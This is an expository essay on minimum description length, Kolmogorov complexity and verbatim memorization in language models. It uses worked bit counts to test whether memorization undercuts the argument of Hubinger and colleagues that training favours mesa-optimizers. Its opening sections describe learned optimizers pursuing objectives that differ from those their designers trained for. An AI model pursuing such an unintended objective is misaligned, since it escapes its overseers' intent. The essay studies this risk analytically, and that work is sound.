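# Two-part description length and verbatim memorization: what stored data show about compression pressure and mesa-optimizers

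## The claim, the objection and the terms needed to judge them

The description length of a dataset is the number of bits in a message from which a reader could rebuild the data exactly. Statisticians use it to choose between models. Patterns make shorter messages possible, so the model that allows the shortest total message has captured the most pattern. The same quantity appears in an AI safety argument about what kind of program neural network training is likely to produce.

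In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed that training generally favours models of low complexity, and that a procedure that searches for good answers takes fewer bits to write down than a table of the answers. Training may therefore favour a model that runs its own search, which they named a mesa-optimizer. This worried them because nobody specifies the objective of such a search, and it may differ from the one the designers trained for. In the LessWrong essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) defends a general form of the premise, that evolved and trained systems favour compact policies by default.

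One objection starts from the finding that larger language models reproduce more of their training text word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of 19 percentage points in the share of test passages a model could complete exactly, on a sample weighted toward repeated text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, report that memorization also grows with model size across six model families. The objector reasons that a model under strong pressure to keep its description short would not use space on literal copies, so the pressure must be weak and the case for mesa-optimizers loses its main premise. Neither paper draws that inference.

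One reply is that even the shortest description of a body of data contains literal copies of everything in the data that has no pattern. If so, a model under strong pressure to compress could still store copies, and we have to ask which items it copies and how many. Whether this reply works depends on some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Code length and incompressible strings

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and three bits settle a choice among eight. More generally, an outcome of probability P takes

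L = −log₂ P

bits in a code built for those probabilities. An outcome of probability 1/8 takes three bits, and an outcome that was certain takes none. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats this link between codes and probabilities as the most important observation in the subject. Rounding aside, every probability distribution has a matching code and every code a matching distribution, so good prediction and short description amount to the same thing.

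His tutorial compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. In one of them, about a fifth of the digits are 1s, in no particular order. A code for a coin with that bias uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0, or about 7,220 bits in total. The saving comes from a statistical tendency, that 0s are more common than 1s, and the message is still about 72% as long as the string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then halts. It doesn't require a choice of probabilities. Another of Grünwald's strings is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line loop of 43 characters prints it, which is 344 bits at eight bits a character. Doubling the string's length would change a number in the loop but add no characters. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is, with overwhelming probability,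 a print command followed by all 10,000 digits, so doubling the number of tosses would double the program's length.

Counting shows why. A program is itself a string of bits. There is one string of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than n − c bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, the share with such a program is below 2^(n−c) / 2^n = 2^(−c). That is less than one string in a thousand for c = 10 and less than one in a million for c = 20, however long the strings are. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states that at least half of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than one bit, and at least three quarters cannot be shortened by more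 than two. A string is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself, so nearly all strings are incompressible.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the counting argument holds for every code from which a reader can recover the original, whatever kind of program prints it. On their account, a neural network that can reproduce a million coin tosses must hold about a million bits, whatever its architecture.

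Suppose we append 5,000 coin tosses to 5,000 digits of the repeating pattern 0001. A program of roughly 5,400 bits prints the result, and more than nine tenths of that program is a literal copy of the tosses. No program can be much shorter, because the tosses alone need 5,000 bits. This example is the simplest form of the reply to the objection. Grünwald and Vitányi make the general point that one can read the shortest program for any string as a part that covers the regular aspects followed by a part that covers the irregular ones.

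The choice of programming language affects K(x) by at most a constant, which is negligible for long strings but can dominate for short ones. No program can compute K(x) in general, so a compressor gives only an upper limit, and nobody can certify that a particular memorized paragraph had no shorter description. The code must also be fixed before anyone sees the data. People who have already seen the 10,000 tosses can agree to call them "1" and send a single bit, but their codebook must then contain all 10,000 bits.

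Data can also look random and still be compressible. The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a theory on this gap. A good pseudorandom generator and its starting value make a very short program for the generator's output, but an observer with limited computing time and no access to the starting value cannot tell that output from coin tosses. K(x) assumes unlimited computing time. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each prediction, so it may have to copy data that an ideal compressor would generate from a rule. K(x) is therefore a lower bound on what real models store.

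### What a network's weights and loss have to do with bits

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training, the model receives real text, and the training loss measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log P over those tokens, where P is the probability the model gave each one. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

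The loss is thus a code length. Summed over a text, with logarithms to base 2, it gives the number of bits needed to encode the text for a reader who already has the model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use this to measure memorization. They calculate the compressed length from the model's probabilities, without producing a compressed file.

Verbatim memorization means storing a particular training item so that the model can reproduce it exactly where general rules would not produce it. If a training document contains a seven-digit telephone number whose digits follow no pattern, a model that has not stored the number can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, and encoding the number takes 23.3 bits. A model that has stored it might give each correct digit a probability of 0.99, which reduces the total to about 0.1 bits.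 The 31 digits of 2^100, an example that Morris and colleagues use, would take 103 bits if guessed blindly, but a model that can multiply can work them out without having stored them. Both models would print the right digits on request, but only the one that stored the telephone number shows verbatim memorization.

When a model memorizes a telephone number, the bits that disappear from its loss are stored in its weights. A description length should count both, and the two-part code does this by encoding the model first and then the data with the model's help. A model's capacity, the number of bits about its training data that it can hold, is limited. From experiments on random strings, Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, one telephone number uses the capacity of six or seven parameters.

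The ordinary training loss measures how well a model fits the data and does not include the length of the model's own description. A network large enough to store its whole training set could copy it into its weights and bring the loss nearly to zero. Any compression pressure, meaning any tendency of training to favor models with shorter descriptions, must therefore come from something other than this loss. Hubinger and colleagues suggest three sources: the limited size of the model, explicit penalties on the weights, and a bias of network architectures toward simple functions.

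### Search, lookup and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. The definition depends on this internal procedure rather than on how the system behaves. Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but does not search through alternatives, as its designer did.

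Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible settings of the weights for those with low loss. It is called the base optimizer because it selects the model. If the selected model also runs a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best, it is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues take the prefix from a Greek word that they translate as "below". Here, search means producing an output by generating candidates and selecting one that scores well on an objective, and lookup means retrieving a stored answer for the input. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model that only looks up answers in a table can never be a mesa-optimizer.

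If the route through a maze passes 1,000 junctions, each with two ways on, a list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits. A program that explores routes until one reaches the exit might take 3,000 bits (an invented but plausible figure), and it works on any maze it receives as input. The list is shorter for one maze of this size, but the lists for ten would take 10,000 bits in total, while the search program would still take 3,000. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a single maze so long that a search program would be shorter than its list of turns.

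However, a short procedure need not be a search. The loop that prints 0001, for example, compares no candidates. Hubinger and colleagues say that simple rules solve tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search for it. Many compact rules compute an answer directly, without a lookup table or a search, so showing that a lookup table is too long does not by itself show that compression favors search.

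### Three questions inside one dispute

The objection moves from an observation about copies to a conclusion about mesa-optimizers, and on the way it treats three separate questions as one.

The amount a model stores is measured in bits, and it cannot be determined from exact reproduction alone. Suppose two networks both print the mixed string of pattern and coin tosses without error. One stores a copy of all 10,000 digits, while the other stores a short rule and 5,000 copied digits. A test that checks only the output would give them the same score, though the first stores nearly twice as much.

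The amount of data a network stores is at best indirect evidence of how strongly training favours short models, because a larger network has more room and may store more copies mainly for that reason. The preference is also disputed on grounds unrelated to memorization. johnswentworth argues that a compact policy leaves more parameters free to vary, so it occupies a larger volume of weight space and training is more likely to find it. Ivan Vendrov replies in a comment on the essay that the usual penalty on weights favours weights of small magnitude, which is a different property from a short description.

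The mesa-optimizer argument depends on which procedure a model uses for the regular part of its data, and a count of copied passages does not show this. How a model handles telephone numbers does not show whether it solves mazes by lookup, by a direct rule or by search. Hubinger and colleagues limited the claim to tasks with common structure, and they expected compression to do little for a classifier trained on random noise. Copies of patternless text are therefore outside the argument's scope, but copies of text that a rule could have generated would count against it, since strong compression pressure should have replaced them with the rule.

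To judge the argument, we first need to work out the shortest description of data that have both a rule and exceptions, and which items are worth storing in a model of limited capacity. We then need to know whether gradient descent minimizes anything like the length of that description. After that, we can compare measurements of verbatim storage, and of how it grows with model size, with what we would expect under strong compression, and examine evidence from inside networks on whether they keep rules and stored items apart. Finally, we can ask whether the procedure that handles the remaining, regular part of the data would be a search.

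## Writing a two-part code for data that have a rule and exceptions

A two-part code describes a body of data D by first stating a model M and then stating D with the model's help. Its length in bits is

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model part and L(D|M) is the length of the data part. The data part covers the residual, which is whatever a reader who knows the general rules still needs in order to rebuild the data. A more detailed model usually leaves a smaller residual but takes more bits to state, so the best model is the one with the lowest total. Grünwald gives the example of a table of heights from which someone dropped an object, with the time each fall took. A short message for this table gives the coefficients of Newton's law, then the heights, then the small differences between the measured times and the predicted ones.

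The idea is older than the name "minimum description length". In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) proposed that the best classification of a collection of things is the one that gives the shortest message describing them. The message describes the typical properties of each class, then gives each thing's class and its deviations from what is typical, instead of listing every measurement in full. Finer classes leave smaller deviations but take longer to describe, so minimizing the total length also determines how many classes to use.

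Ten years later Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, applied the same reasoning to time series. The number of digits needed to write down a series depends on the assumed model, and minimizing that number gives both the number of parameters and their values. According to Grünwald, Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by then but developed his own ideas mostly independently, influenced by Kolmogorov and the statistician Akaike. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits Rissanen with the general construction and with working out how precisely to state a parameter. With n observations, the best precision is on the order of 1/√n, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, or roughly 5 bits for 1,000 observations and 10 bits for a million. Extra digits would lengthen the model part by more than they shortened the data part.

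### The procedure, with 1,000 inputs

Quinlan and Rivest (1989) set up the task as a communication problem in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Two people have the same table of inputs, but only one has the column of outputs and must send it to the other. The inputs add nothing to the message length because both people already have them.

1. Agree with the receiver on a language for rules and a code for exceptions, before seeing the outputs.
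2. State a rule that predicts an output for every input.
3. State how many inputs break the rule, and which ones.
4. State the correct outputs for those inputs.
5. Add up the lengths, do the same for rival rules, and send the shortest message.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each with an 8-bit output, so a plain table of the outputs takes 8,000 bits. Suppose also that a 300-bit rule predicts 950 of the outputs correctly and the other 50 follow no pattern.

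The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. There are "1,000 choose 50" ways to pick which 50 inputs are exceptions, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 282. Naming each position separately would take about 500 bits, but some 214 of those would only record the order of the list, which the receiver does not need. The 50 correct outputs take 8 bits each, or 400 bits. The whole message is therefore

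300 + 10 + 282 + 400 = 992 bits.

The 992-bit message is about an eighth as long as the plain table. The exception record takes up 692 of those bits, or 70%, and stores the 50 outputs verbatim along with their positions.

Now suppose the language also contains a cruder rule and a more detailed one. The same arithmetic gives these totals:

| Description | Outputs predicted correctly | Rule (bits) | Exception record (bits) | Total (bits) |
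|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | none | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Crude rule | 850 | 100 | 1,815 | 1,915 |
| Original rule | 950 | 300 | 692 | 992 |
| Detailed rule | 990 | 900 | 168 | 1,068 |

The detailed rule makes a fifth as many errors as the original, but it is 600 bits longer and shortens the list of exceptions by only 524 bits. A perfect rule would give a shorter message than the original only if it took fewer than 982 bits, since the sender would still need 10 bits to say that there are no exceptions. To get the shortest message, the sender leaves some errors in the rule and lists the corrections separately.

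Like the original rule, a further rule shortens the code only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. Removing one of the 50 exceptions saves 8 bits for its value and about 4.2 bits for its position, or 12.2 bits in all. Removing ten saves 124 bits. Removing all 50 saves 682 bits, an average of nearly 14, because positions take more bits per exception as exceptions become rarer. A further rule must therefore take less than about 12 to 14 bits for each exception it removes, which is less than two characters of program at eight bits a character.

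A model that returns probabilities, as a language model does, needs no explicit list of exceptions. Suppose it gives the rule's output a probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other 255 possible outputs. Each of the 950 regular outputs then takes 0.07 bits, and each exception takes 12.3 bits. The total is 686 bits, almost the same as the 692 bits of the list. Quinlan and Rivest note that if the sender transmits the pattern of exceptions one input at a time, and estimates the chance of an exception from the frequency so far, the message takes exactly as many bits as stating the number of exceptions and then their positions. If a neural network had learned only the rule, the exception record would thus appear as training loss. Whether some of it belongs in the weights instead depends on how scarce capacity is.

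### The same rule with a million inputs

With 1,000,000 inputs and the same 5% rate of exceptions, the rule still takes 300 bits. The 50,000 exceptions take 20 bits for their number, about 286,400 for their positions and 400,000 for their values.

| Inputs | Exceptions | Rule (bits) | Exception record (bits) | Record's share of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 300 | 692 | 69.8% |
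| 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 6,872 | 95.8% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 68,649 | 99.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 300 | 686,408 | 99.96% |

If nothing shorter describes the exceptions, the code at the bottom of the table is as good as the one at the top. The rule has a fixed length, while the record grows with the data. Wallace and Boulton found the same division in their code, where the description of the classes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of things. When there are many things, the messages about individual things therefore make up most of the code's length.

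This matters for the objection about memorization, because the share of a code that is verbatim record is a poor measure of how well someone has compressed the data. For the million inputs, a plain table is 100% verbatim record and the best code is 99.96%, but the table takes 8,000,000 bits and the best code takes about 687,000, a twelfth as much. To tell strong compression from weak, we can compare the amount stored with the amount the best description would store, or check whether the record contains items that the rule already covers.

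The result assumes that exceptions keep appearing at the same rate and that they have no pattern of their own. Real data may not meet these assumptions. If the million inputs contained only the original 50 exceptions, the record would take about 1,200 bits instead of 686,000. The second assumption is harder to satisfy with more data. For example, a further rule might take 400 bits and correct one exception in ten without introducing new errors. With 1,000 inputs, it would remove five exceptions and shorten the record by 62 bits, so the sender would leave it out. With a million inputs, it would remove 5,000 exceptions and shorten the record by about 61,600 bits, so the sender would include it.

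An ideal compressor therefore adopts more rules as its data grow. Grünwald observes the same for polynomials fitted to noisy points on a curve that is not itself a polynomial, where the degree that gives the shortest description rises with the number of points. If natural data contain many such minor rules, the model part keeps growing too, and the stored share approaches 100% only if new rules appear more slowly than new exceptions. At every data size, though, a strong compressor would have removed any exceptions that a rule could describe in fewer bits. Large datasets are therefore a stricter test, because a pattern that repeats thousands of times should no longer be among the stored exceptions.

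### Exceptions in decision trees

Quinlan and Rivest used the rule-with-exceptions code to learn decision trees. A decision tree classifies an item through a sequence of questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, and each leaf has a default class. The tree is the rule, and the exceptions are the items whose class differs from the default at their leaf. With only two classes, the sender doesn't have to state the correct class of an exception, because it must be the other one.

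Their small example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind and classed as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. Sending the 14 classes directly takes 14 bits. A tree with five leaves classifies every morning correctly, but it takes 18.2 bits, and recording that no leaf has an exception takes another 5.6, for a total of 23.8. A tree that asks only about humidity needs 11.9 bits for its exceptions, but by their formulas the tree takes another 7. A single leaf that calls every morning suitable takes about 16 bits, including its five exceptions, which is the shortest of the three trees. With only 14 mornings, adding questions to the tree takes more bits than it saves on exceptions, even though a perfect tree exists.

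On six larger data sets, Quinlan and Rivest grew each tree as far as possible and then cut back every question that did not shorten the total description. They used two thirds of each data set to grow the tree and the rest to test it, and compared the results with those of C4, a well-regarded tree-learning program. The trees chosen by description length were smaller than C4's on three data sets, larger on two, and the same on the sixth. They were probably too small on two data sets. On one of these, Endgame, the description-length tree had 15 leaves and misclassified 17.9% of new items, while C4's trees averaged 63 leaves and misclassified 13.6%. Quinlan and Rivest suspected that their code for trees or exceptions was still inefficient. When they counted every bit of the data part twice, the Endgame tree grew to 35 leaves and its error fell to 11.5%, but they had no theory to justify the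 double counting.

### How wasteful codes change the choice

The Endgame result is an instance of a general problem. Quinlan and Rivest point out that an inefficient code for trees leads to trees that are too small, and an inefficient code for exceptions leads to trees that are too large. The second error happens easily in the 1,000-input example. If the sender names the position of every exception separately, each exception takes 18 bits, 10 for the position and 8 for the value. The total is then 300 + 10 + 900 = 1,210 bits with the 300-bit rule and 900 + 10 + 180 = 1,090 bits with the 900-bit rule. The detailed rule now gives the shorter description, although the data have not changed.

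Later work on lists of if-then rules ran into a similar problem. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories* (Quinlan, 1994) reported that a common way of applying the principle to such data could choose rules that predict poorly, and added a simple bias to compensate. *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)* (Quinlan, 1995) replaced that ad hoc bias with a new code, which gave a small but useful gain in accuracy across 25 data sets.

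In *Compression-Based Pruning of Decision Lists*, Pfahringer traced the original problem to coding all exceptions in one global list. He instead coded the exceptions separately for the items each rule covers, much as Quinlan and Rivest had done for each leaf of a tree. This worked well on artificial data but failed badly on some small natural data sets. On one about soybean diseases, the error rate rose from 7.8% to 27.8% because the code used so many bits for rules that pruning removed useful ones. Giving the data part more weight fixed this on the small data set where he tried it.

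Pfahringer then stopped counting the bits needed to encode the rules, and the soybean error fell to 7.3%, with about three fifths as many tests as in the unpruned list. The method still penalizes long lists, because each additional rule creates another group of items, and the sender must use bits for every group, even one with no exceptions. The five error-free leaves in the Saturday example took 5.6 bits for the same reason. However, his search could only shorten a list that another program had produced, so the result does not show that one can generally ignore the length of the rules.

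These corrections affect how to interpret a stored record. A learner may keep many exceptions because few rules in the data save more bits than they take to state, or because the learner's language needs many bits to state rules. The second case can look like a preference for memorizing, when the learner's language is just poorly suited to expressing the rules.

### Dependence on the model language

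The choice of language can decide whether stating a rule shortens the message. Suppose the 300-bit rule takes 9,000 bits in a language unsuited to it. For 1,000 inputs, the shortest description in that language is the plain table, which is entirely a literal copy of the data. For a million inputs, using the rule gives a total of about 695,000 bits, only 1.3% more than in the better language. The worse language adds at most a fixed number of bits, however many inputs there are, as with Kolmogorov complexity.

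In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) call a two-part code universal if its shortest description of any data set is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code, where the constant does not depend on the data. A code qualifies if it can express every computable model and if at least one of its descriptions of each model is within a constant of the length of the shortest program that computes that model. A neural network of fixed size can't express every computable model, so its code is never universal in this strict sense.

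Even a universal two-part code isn't the shortest possible code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that two-part codes are generally suboptimal among the codes one can build from a family of models. In the example, the sender could transmit the same 1,000 outputs with the crude rule and a long list of exceptions, the original rule and a shorter list, or the detailed rule and a very short one. Reserving a message for each of these is one source of waste, because the sender will only ever use the shortest. Statisticians have since developed codes without a separate model part, an approach Grünwald calls refined minimum description length. These codes avoid much of the arbitrariness in choosing a language for rules, but they lose the visible division between rule and exceptions that makes the two-part code useful here.

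### When the model part contains the exceptions

The model part of a shortest code can hold more than general rules, as Grünwald and Langford show with a constructed problem in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. Each item has a yes-or-no label, and the code names a rule and then lists the positions of the rule's errors. There is one good rule, which is wrong on 20% of items, and infinitely many bad rules, each wrong on almost 36%.

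For m items, listing the good rule's errors takes about 0.72m bits. Each bad rule is always right on slightly more than 28% of the items and guesses at random on the rest. The chance that a given bad rule fits all m labels is therefore slightly more than 2^(−0.72m), so among roughly 2^(0.72m) bad rules, one will probably fit them all by luck. Identifying that rule takes slightly fewer bits than listing the good rule's errors, so the shortest code uses the lucky rule. This happens however large m is, and the rule used is always wrong on nearly 36% of new items.

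In this case the name of the lucky rule replaces the exception list. The name is long because it has to pick one rule out of an enormous number, and this rule stands out only because it happens to match the labels. The data part is empty, but the message contains about as much literal information about the labels as before. Grünwald and Langford designed their problem to produce this failure, and they show that a different selection method avoids it. Even so, their result means that what appears in the model part need not be a generalization.

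### Searching for the shortest code

In general, nobody can find the shortest two-part code and know that it is the shortest. Adriaans and Vitányi show in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that when one searches for ever shorter codes, each improvement may take arbitrarily long to compute, and the searcher may never know whether a still shorter code exists. They also show that a shorter code can come with a model that fits the data worse than the previous one did, even though the model in the shortest code has almost the best fit. This can happen because the description of an intermediate model may itself be badly compressed, so the total length can fall when a worse model is described more efficiently.

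Restricting the language makes the length of any given code easy to calculate, but finding the shortest code can still be hard. Quinlan and Rivest thought that finding the best decision tree under their measure was probably infeasible, so they grew large trees and pruned them.

Which data count as exceptions therefore depends on which rules someone has tried. Grünwald describes noise as the bits left over once a model is given, and notes that we can never rule out a different model that would make the same data very compressible. The 692-bit record in the example is the right length only because we assumed that the 50 outputs have no pattern. That assumption is nearly always safe for strings that an experimenter generates at random, as Morris and colleagues did to measure capacity, but nobody can verify it for a memorized paragraph of real text.

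## Deciding which items are worth storing in the model

The sender of a two-part code can spell out a patternless passage in the data part every time it occurs, or copy it into the model part once and refer to that copy. Copying a passage that occurs only once saves nothing, because its bits just move from one part of the message to the other. If the passage occurs many times, one copy can replace many full descriptions. The reply to the objection about memorization depends on this difference, since storing patternless text helps a strong compressor only if the text recurs.

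### How many repetitions justify a copy

Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to describe under the general rules. Storing it in the model takes 240 bits, 200 for the text and 40 for an address, and each occurrence then needs a 20-bit pointer to that address. If the passage occurs once, the total is 260 bits with storage and 200 if it is left in the data part. If it occurs twice, the totals are 280 and 400 bits, and if it occurs ten times, they are 440 and 2,000.

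In general, let an item take c bits per occurrence under the rules, s bits to store and p bits per pointer. Storing it shortens the description if it occurs more than

s / (c − p)

times. For the passage this is 240/180, or 1.33, so the second occurrence is enough. Short items need more repetitions. If an item takes 25 bits under the rules and 65 to store, each 20-bit pointer saves only 5 bits, and the copy begins to save bits at the fourteenth occurrence.

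A language model often needs no separate pointer to a stored item, because the preceding text identifies it. For example, a firm's name followed by "telephone" picks out one number. In a long passage, the opening words serve as the pointer. The model predicts them no better than its general rules allow, but the remaining words then take almost no bits to encode.

The quantity c measures how many bits an item still needs after the model applies its rules, so a model that can multiply gains nothing by storing the digits of 2^100, however often they occur.

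### Hopfield networks that choose their memories

Repetitions in real data are often inexact, so the sender must also decide which version to store. *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (Abudy, Lan and colleagues, 2023) studied this choice in a small Hopfield network, a neural network that stores a set of patterns and responds to an input by retrieving a stored pattern that resembles it. Ordinary training tends to make the network store its training images as they are. Abudy and colleagues instead chose which patterns to store, and how many, by minimizing L(M) + L(D|M). The model part lists the stored images pixel by pixel. The data part gives, for each training image, the index of the closest stored image and the differences between the two.

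The training images were noisy versions of digits drawn on a 9-by-9 pixel grid. In the simplest form of the code, storing a black-and-white image takes 81 bits, and identifying each pixel that differs from the stored image takes 7 bits. If an image differs from its closest memory in 11 pixels, the corrections take 77 bits, which is fewer than storing the image separately. At 12 pixels the corrections take 84 bits, so a separate memory is shorter, provided the extra memory does not lengthen the pointers.

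With 30 noisy versions of each of the ten digits, storing all 300 images would take 24,300 bits. Each image would also need a 9-bit pointer to identify its stored memory, bringing the total to 27,000 bits. Storing only the ten clean digits takes 810 bits, plus 1,200 for the pointers. If the noise changes four pixels per image on average (an invented figure), the corrections take another 8,400 bits, for a total of 10,410.

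Abudy and colleagues searched for the shortest description by repeatedly adding, removing, altering or merging memories at random. As the search went on, it became less likely to accept a change that lengthened the description. The final number of memories usually matched the number of different digits in the training set. In one run with all ten digits, the memories were identical to the clean originals except for two grey pixels. A network trained in the ordinary way, with one memory slot per training image, stored the noisy images almost exactly.

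The mismatches occurred mainly when noise was stronger and each digit had many versions. Some of those images were closer to a different digit, and the match improved after Abudy and colleagues removed them. As the 12-pixel threshold shows, storing an extra memory for a badly distorted digit can be the correct choice under the code.

The experiment is direct evidence that minimizing description length can keep the repeated core of the data in the model and leave one-off variations out. It provides little evidence about ordinary training, because Abudy and colleagues built the objective in and used a search that would be hard to scale. Their code also has no short way to express a shift or rotation of an image, so a shifted digit counts as many separate pixel changes and the model may store it as its own memory. A richer code would describe the shift in a few bits.

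### The structure function

So far the sender could lengthen the model whenever that shortened the whole message. A network has a fixed capacity, so we also need to know the best use of a limited number of model bits. In the early 1970s Kolmogorov proposed a function that describes this. In the notation used here, the structure function is

h(a) = the smallest L(D|M) among models with L(M) ≤ a.

The structure function gives the length of the shortest data part achievable with a model of at most *a* bits. In Kolmogorov's version, a model is a finite set of strings that includes the data, and the data part identifies which member of the set the data are. A set with 2^*m* members needs a data part of *m* bits. For a language model, the data part is the loss summed over the text.

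The string with 5,000 digits of the pattern 0001 followed by 5,000 coin tosses shows the typical shape. A very short model, "any 10,000 digits", leaves a data part of 10,000 bits. A model of about 400 bits can specify the pattern in the first half and allow any digits in the second, which lowers h(a) to 5,000. Each further bit of model can record one toss and shorten the data part by one bit, until the model is a complete copy at about 5,400 bits and the data part is empty.

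No two-part code can be shorter than K(x), apart from a constant, so h(a) can never fall appreciably below K(x) − a. A model that reaches this limit is a sufficient statistic. The smallest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic, which in the example is the 400-bit statement of the pattern. As models grow beyond this size, the best ones record more and more noise while the total code length stays the same, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*.

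The 400-bit model and the 5,400-bit model therefore give equally short descriptions of the string. Grünwald and Vitányi make the same point with a set that contains only the data, which is a sufficient statistic but usually not a minimal one. A model can therefore contain one-off copies even when the total description is short. Whether it does must depend on something else, such as the bits needed for addresses or a separate preference for small models. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001), in *Algorithmic Statistics*, prefer the minimal sufficient statistic on grounds of Ockham's razor.

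The training loss counts only the data part, so it is lowest for the complete copy. To predict what a network of limited size would store under perfect training, we should therefore use h(a) at the network's capacity rather than the minimum of a + h(a).

A model smaller than the minimal sufficient statistic cannot hold every regularity in the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, among models of a given size, the one with the shortest data part is also the best-fitting, within a logarithmic margin. Best-fitting here means that the model misses as few special features of the data as possible. They also proved that h(a) can take almost any shape, as long as a + h(a) never rises. The order in which a growing model should take up regularities therefore depends on the data.

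*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a string in three segments. The first alternates 0 and 1, the second has a 1 in every prime-numbered position, and the third is random. As the permitted model grows, h(a) drops once when the model can encode the alternation and again when it can generate primes. After that, h(a) falls by one bit for each random bit the model stores. Text that contains many facts of different frequencies would give a smoother curve, because each increase in capacity makes room for a few more facts.

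### The price of a bit

Suppose a model has room for C bits, and item k occurs n_k times. The item takes c_k bits per occurrence under the general rules, p_k bits once the model has stored it, and s_k bits to store. The number of data-part bits saved per bit stored is

v_k = n_k (c_k − p_k) / s_k.

If the model stores an item with v = 3 and leaves out one with v = 8, moving one bit of capacity from the first to the second shortens the data part by 5 bits. No such exchange can shorten it further once the model has filled its capacity with items in descending order of v. This assumes that the model can store part of an item, or that each item is small compared with the capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) compares the task to a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag that can carry a limited weight with the goods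 that have the highest value per unit of weight.

An item is worth storing in the model if its v is above the threshold set by the last bit of capacity. This threshold is the number of data-part bits which that last bit saves, and it equals the negative of the structure function's slope at C. For the 200-bit passage, v is 180n/240, or 0.75 for each occurrence. If the threshold is 10, the passage must occur at least 14 times to be worth storing.

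A sender who minimizes the total description length keeps adding bits to the model until another bit would save no more than one bit of data. The break-even of two occurrences assumes that the sender can have as much capacity as is useful. In a network with less capacity than that, each stored bit has to save more than one bit of data, so the network should store less.

Rules and copies can be ranked on the same scale, by the bits they save per bit stored. In the 1,000-input example, the 300-bit rule shortens the data part by 7,308 bits, about 24 per bit of rule. With a million inputs it saves about 24,000 per bit, so it would rank above nearly any copy. A rule that applies rarely can still rank below a copy of a popular passage, and it may be best to leave such a rule out of a small model.

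Once a rule is in the model, copies of the items it generates have a v close to zero. When capacity is scarce, storing them takes up space that could save more bits elsewhere.

### A worked example with Zipf frequencies

In many large texts, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Suppose a text contains a million unrelated items, and item k occurs 1,000,000/k times, rounded down. Each occurrence takes 20 bits under the general rules. Storing an item in the model also takes 20 bits, and the surrounding text identifies the item, so the model needs no addresses or pointers. Then v_k is the number of times item k occurs, and the model should store the most frequent items first.

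| Capacity (bits) | Items stored | Occurrences of the rarest stored item | Price of a bit | Data part (million bits) | Stored items plus data part (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 129.7 | 129.7 |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 38.6 | 40.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 | 2 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 20,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.0 |
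| 40,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |

With two million bits, the model stores every item that occurs ten times or more. These are a tenth of the items but account for 86% of the occurrences. With twenty million bits, it stores everything, including half a million items that occur once. The larger model stores ten times as many items under the same criterion, so storing more does not require a weaker preference for short descriptions.

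The model's second ten million bits store only items that occur once. Storing them reduces the data part to zero but doesn't shorten the total, so the minimal sufficient statistic is ten million bits long, not counting the general rules. If each stored item also needed an address, storing the ones that occur once would lengthen the total. A model trained only on its loss would still store them, because doing so shortens the data part.

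Beyond twenty million bits of capacity, the data give no reason to save space, because even a redundant copy of something a rule already generates displaces nothing useful.

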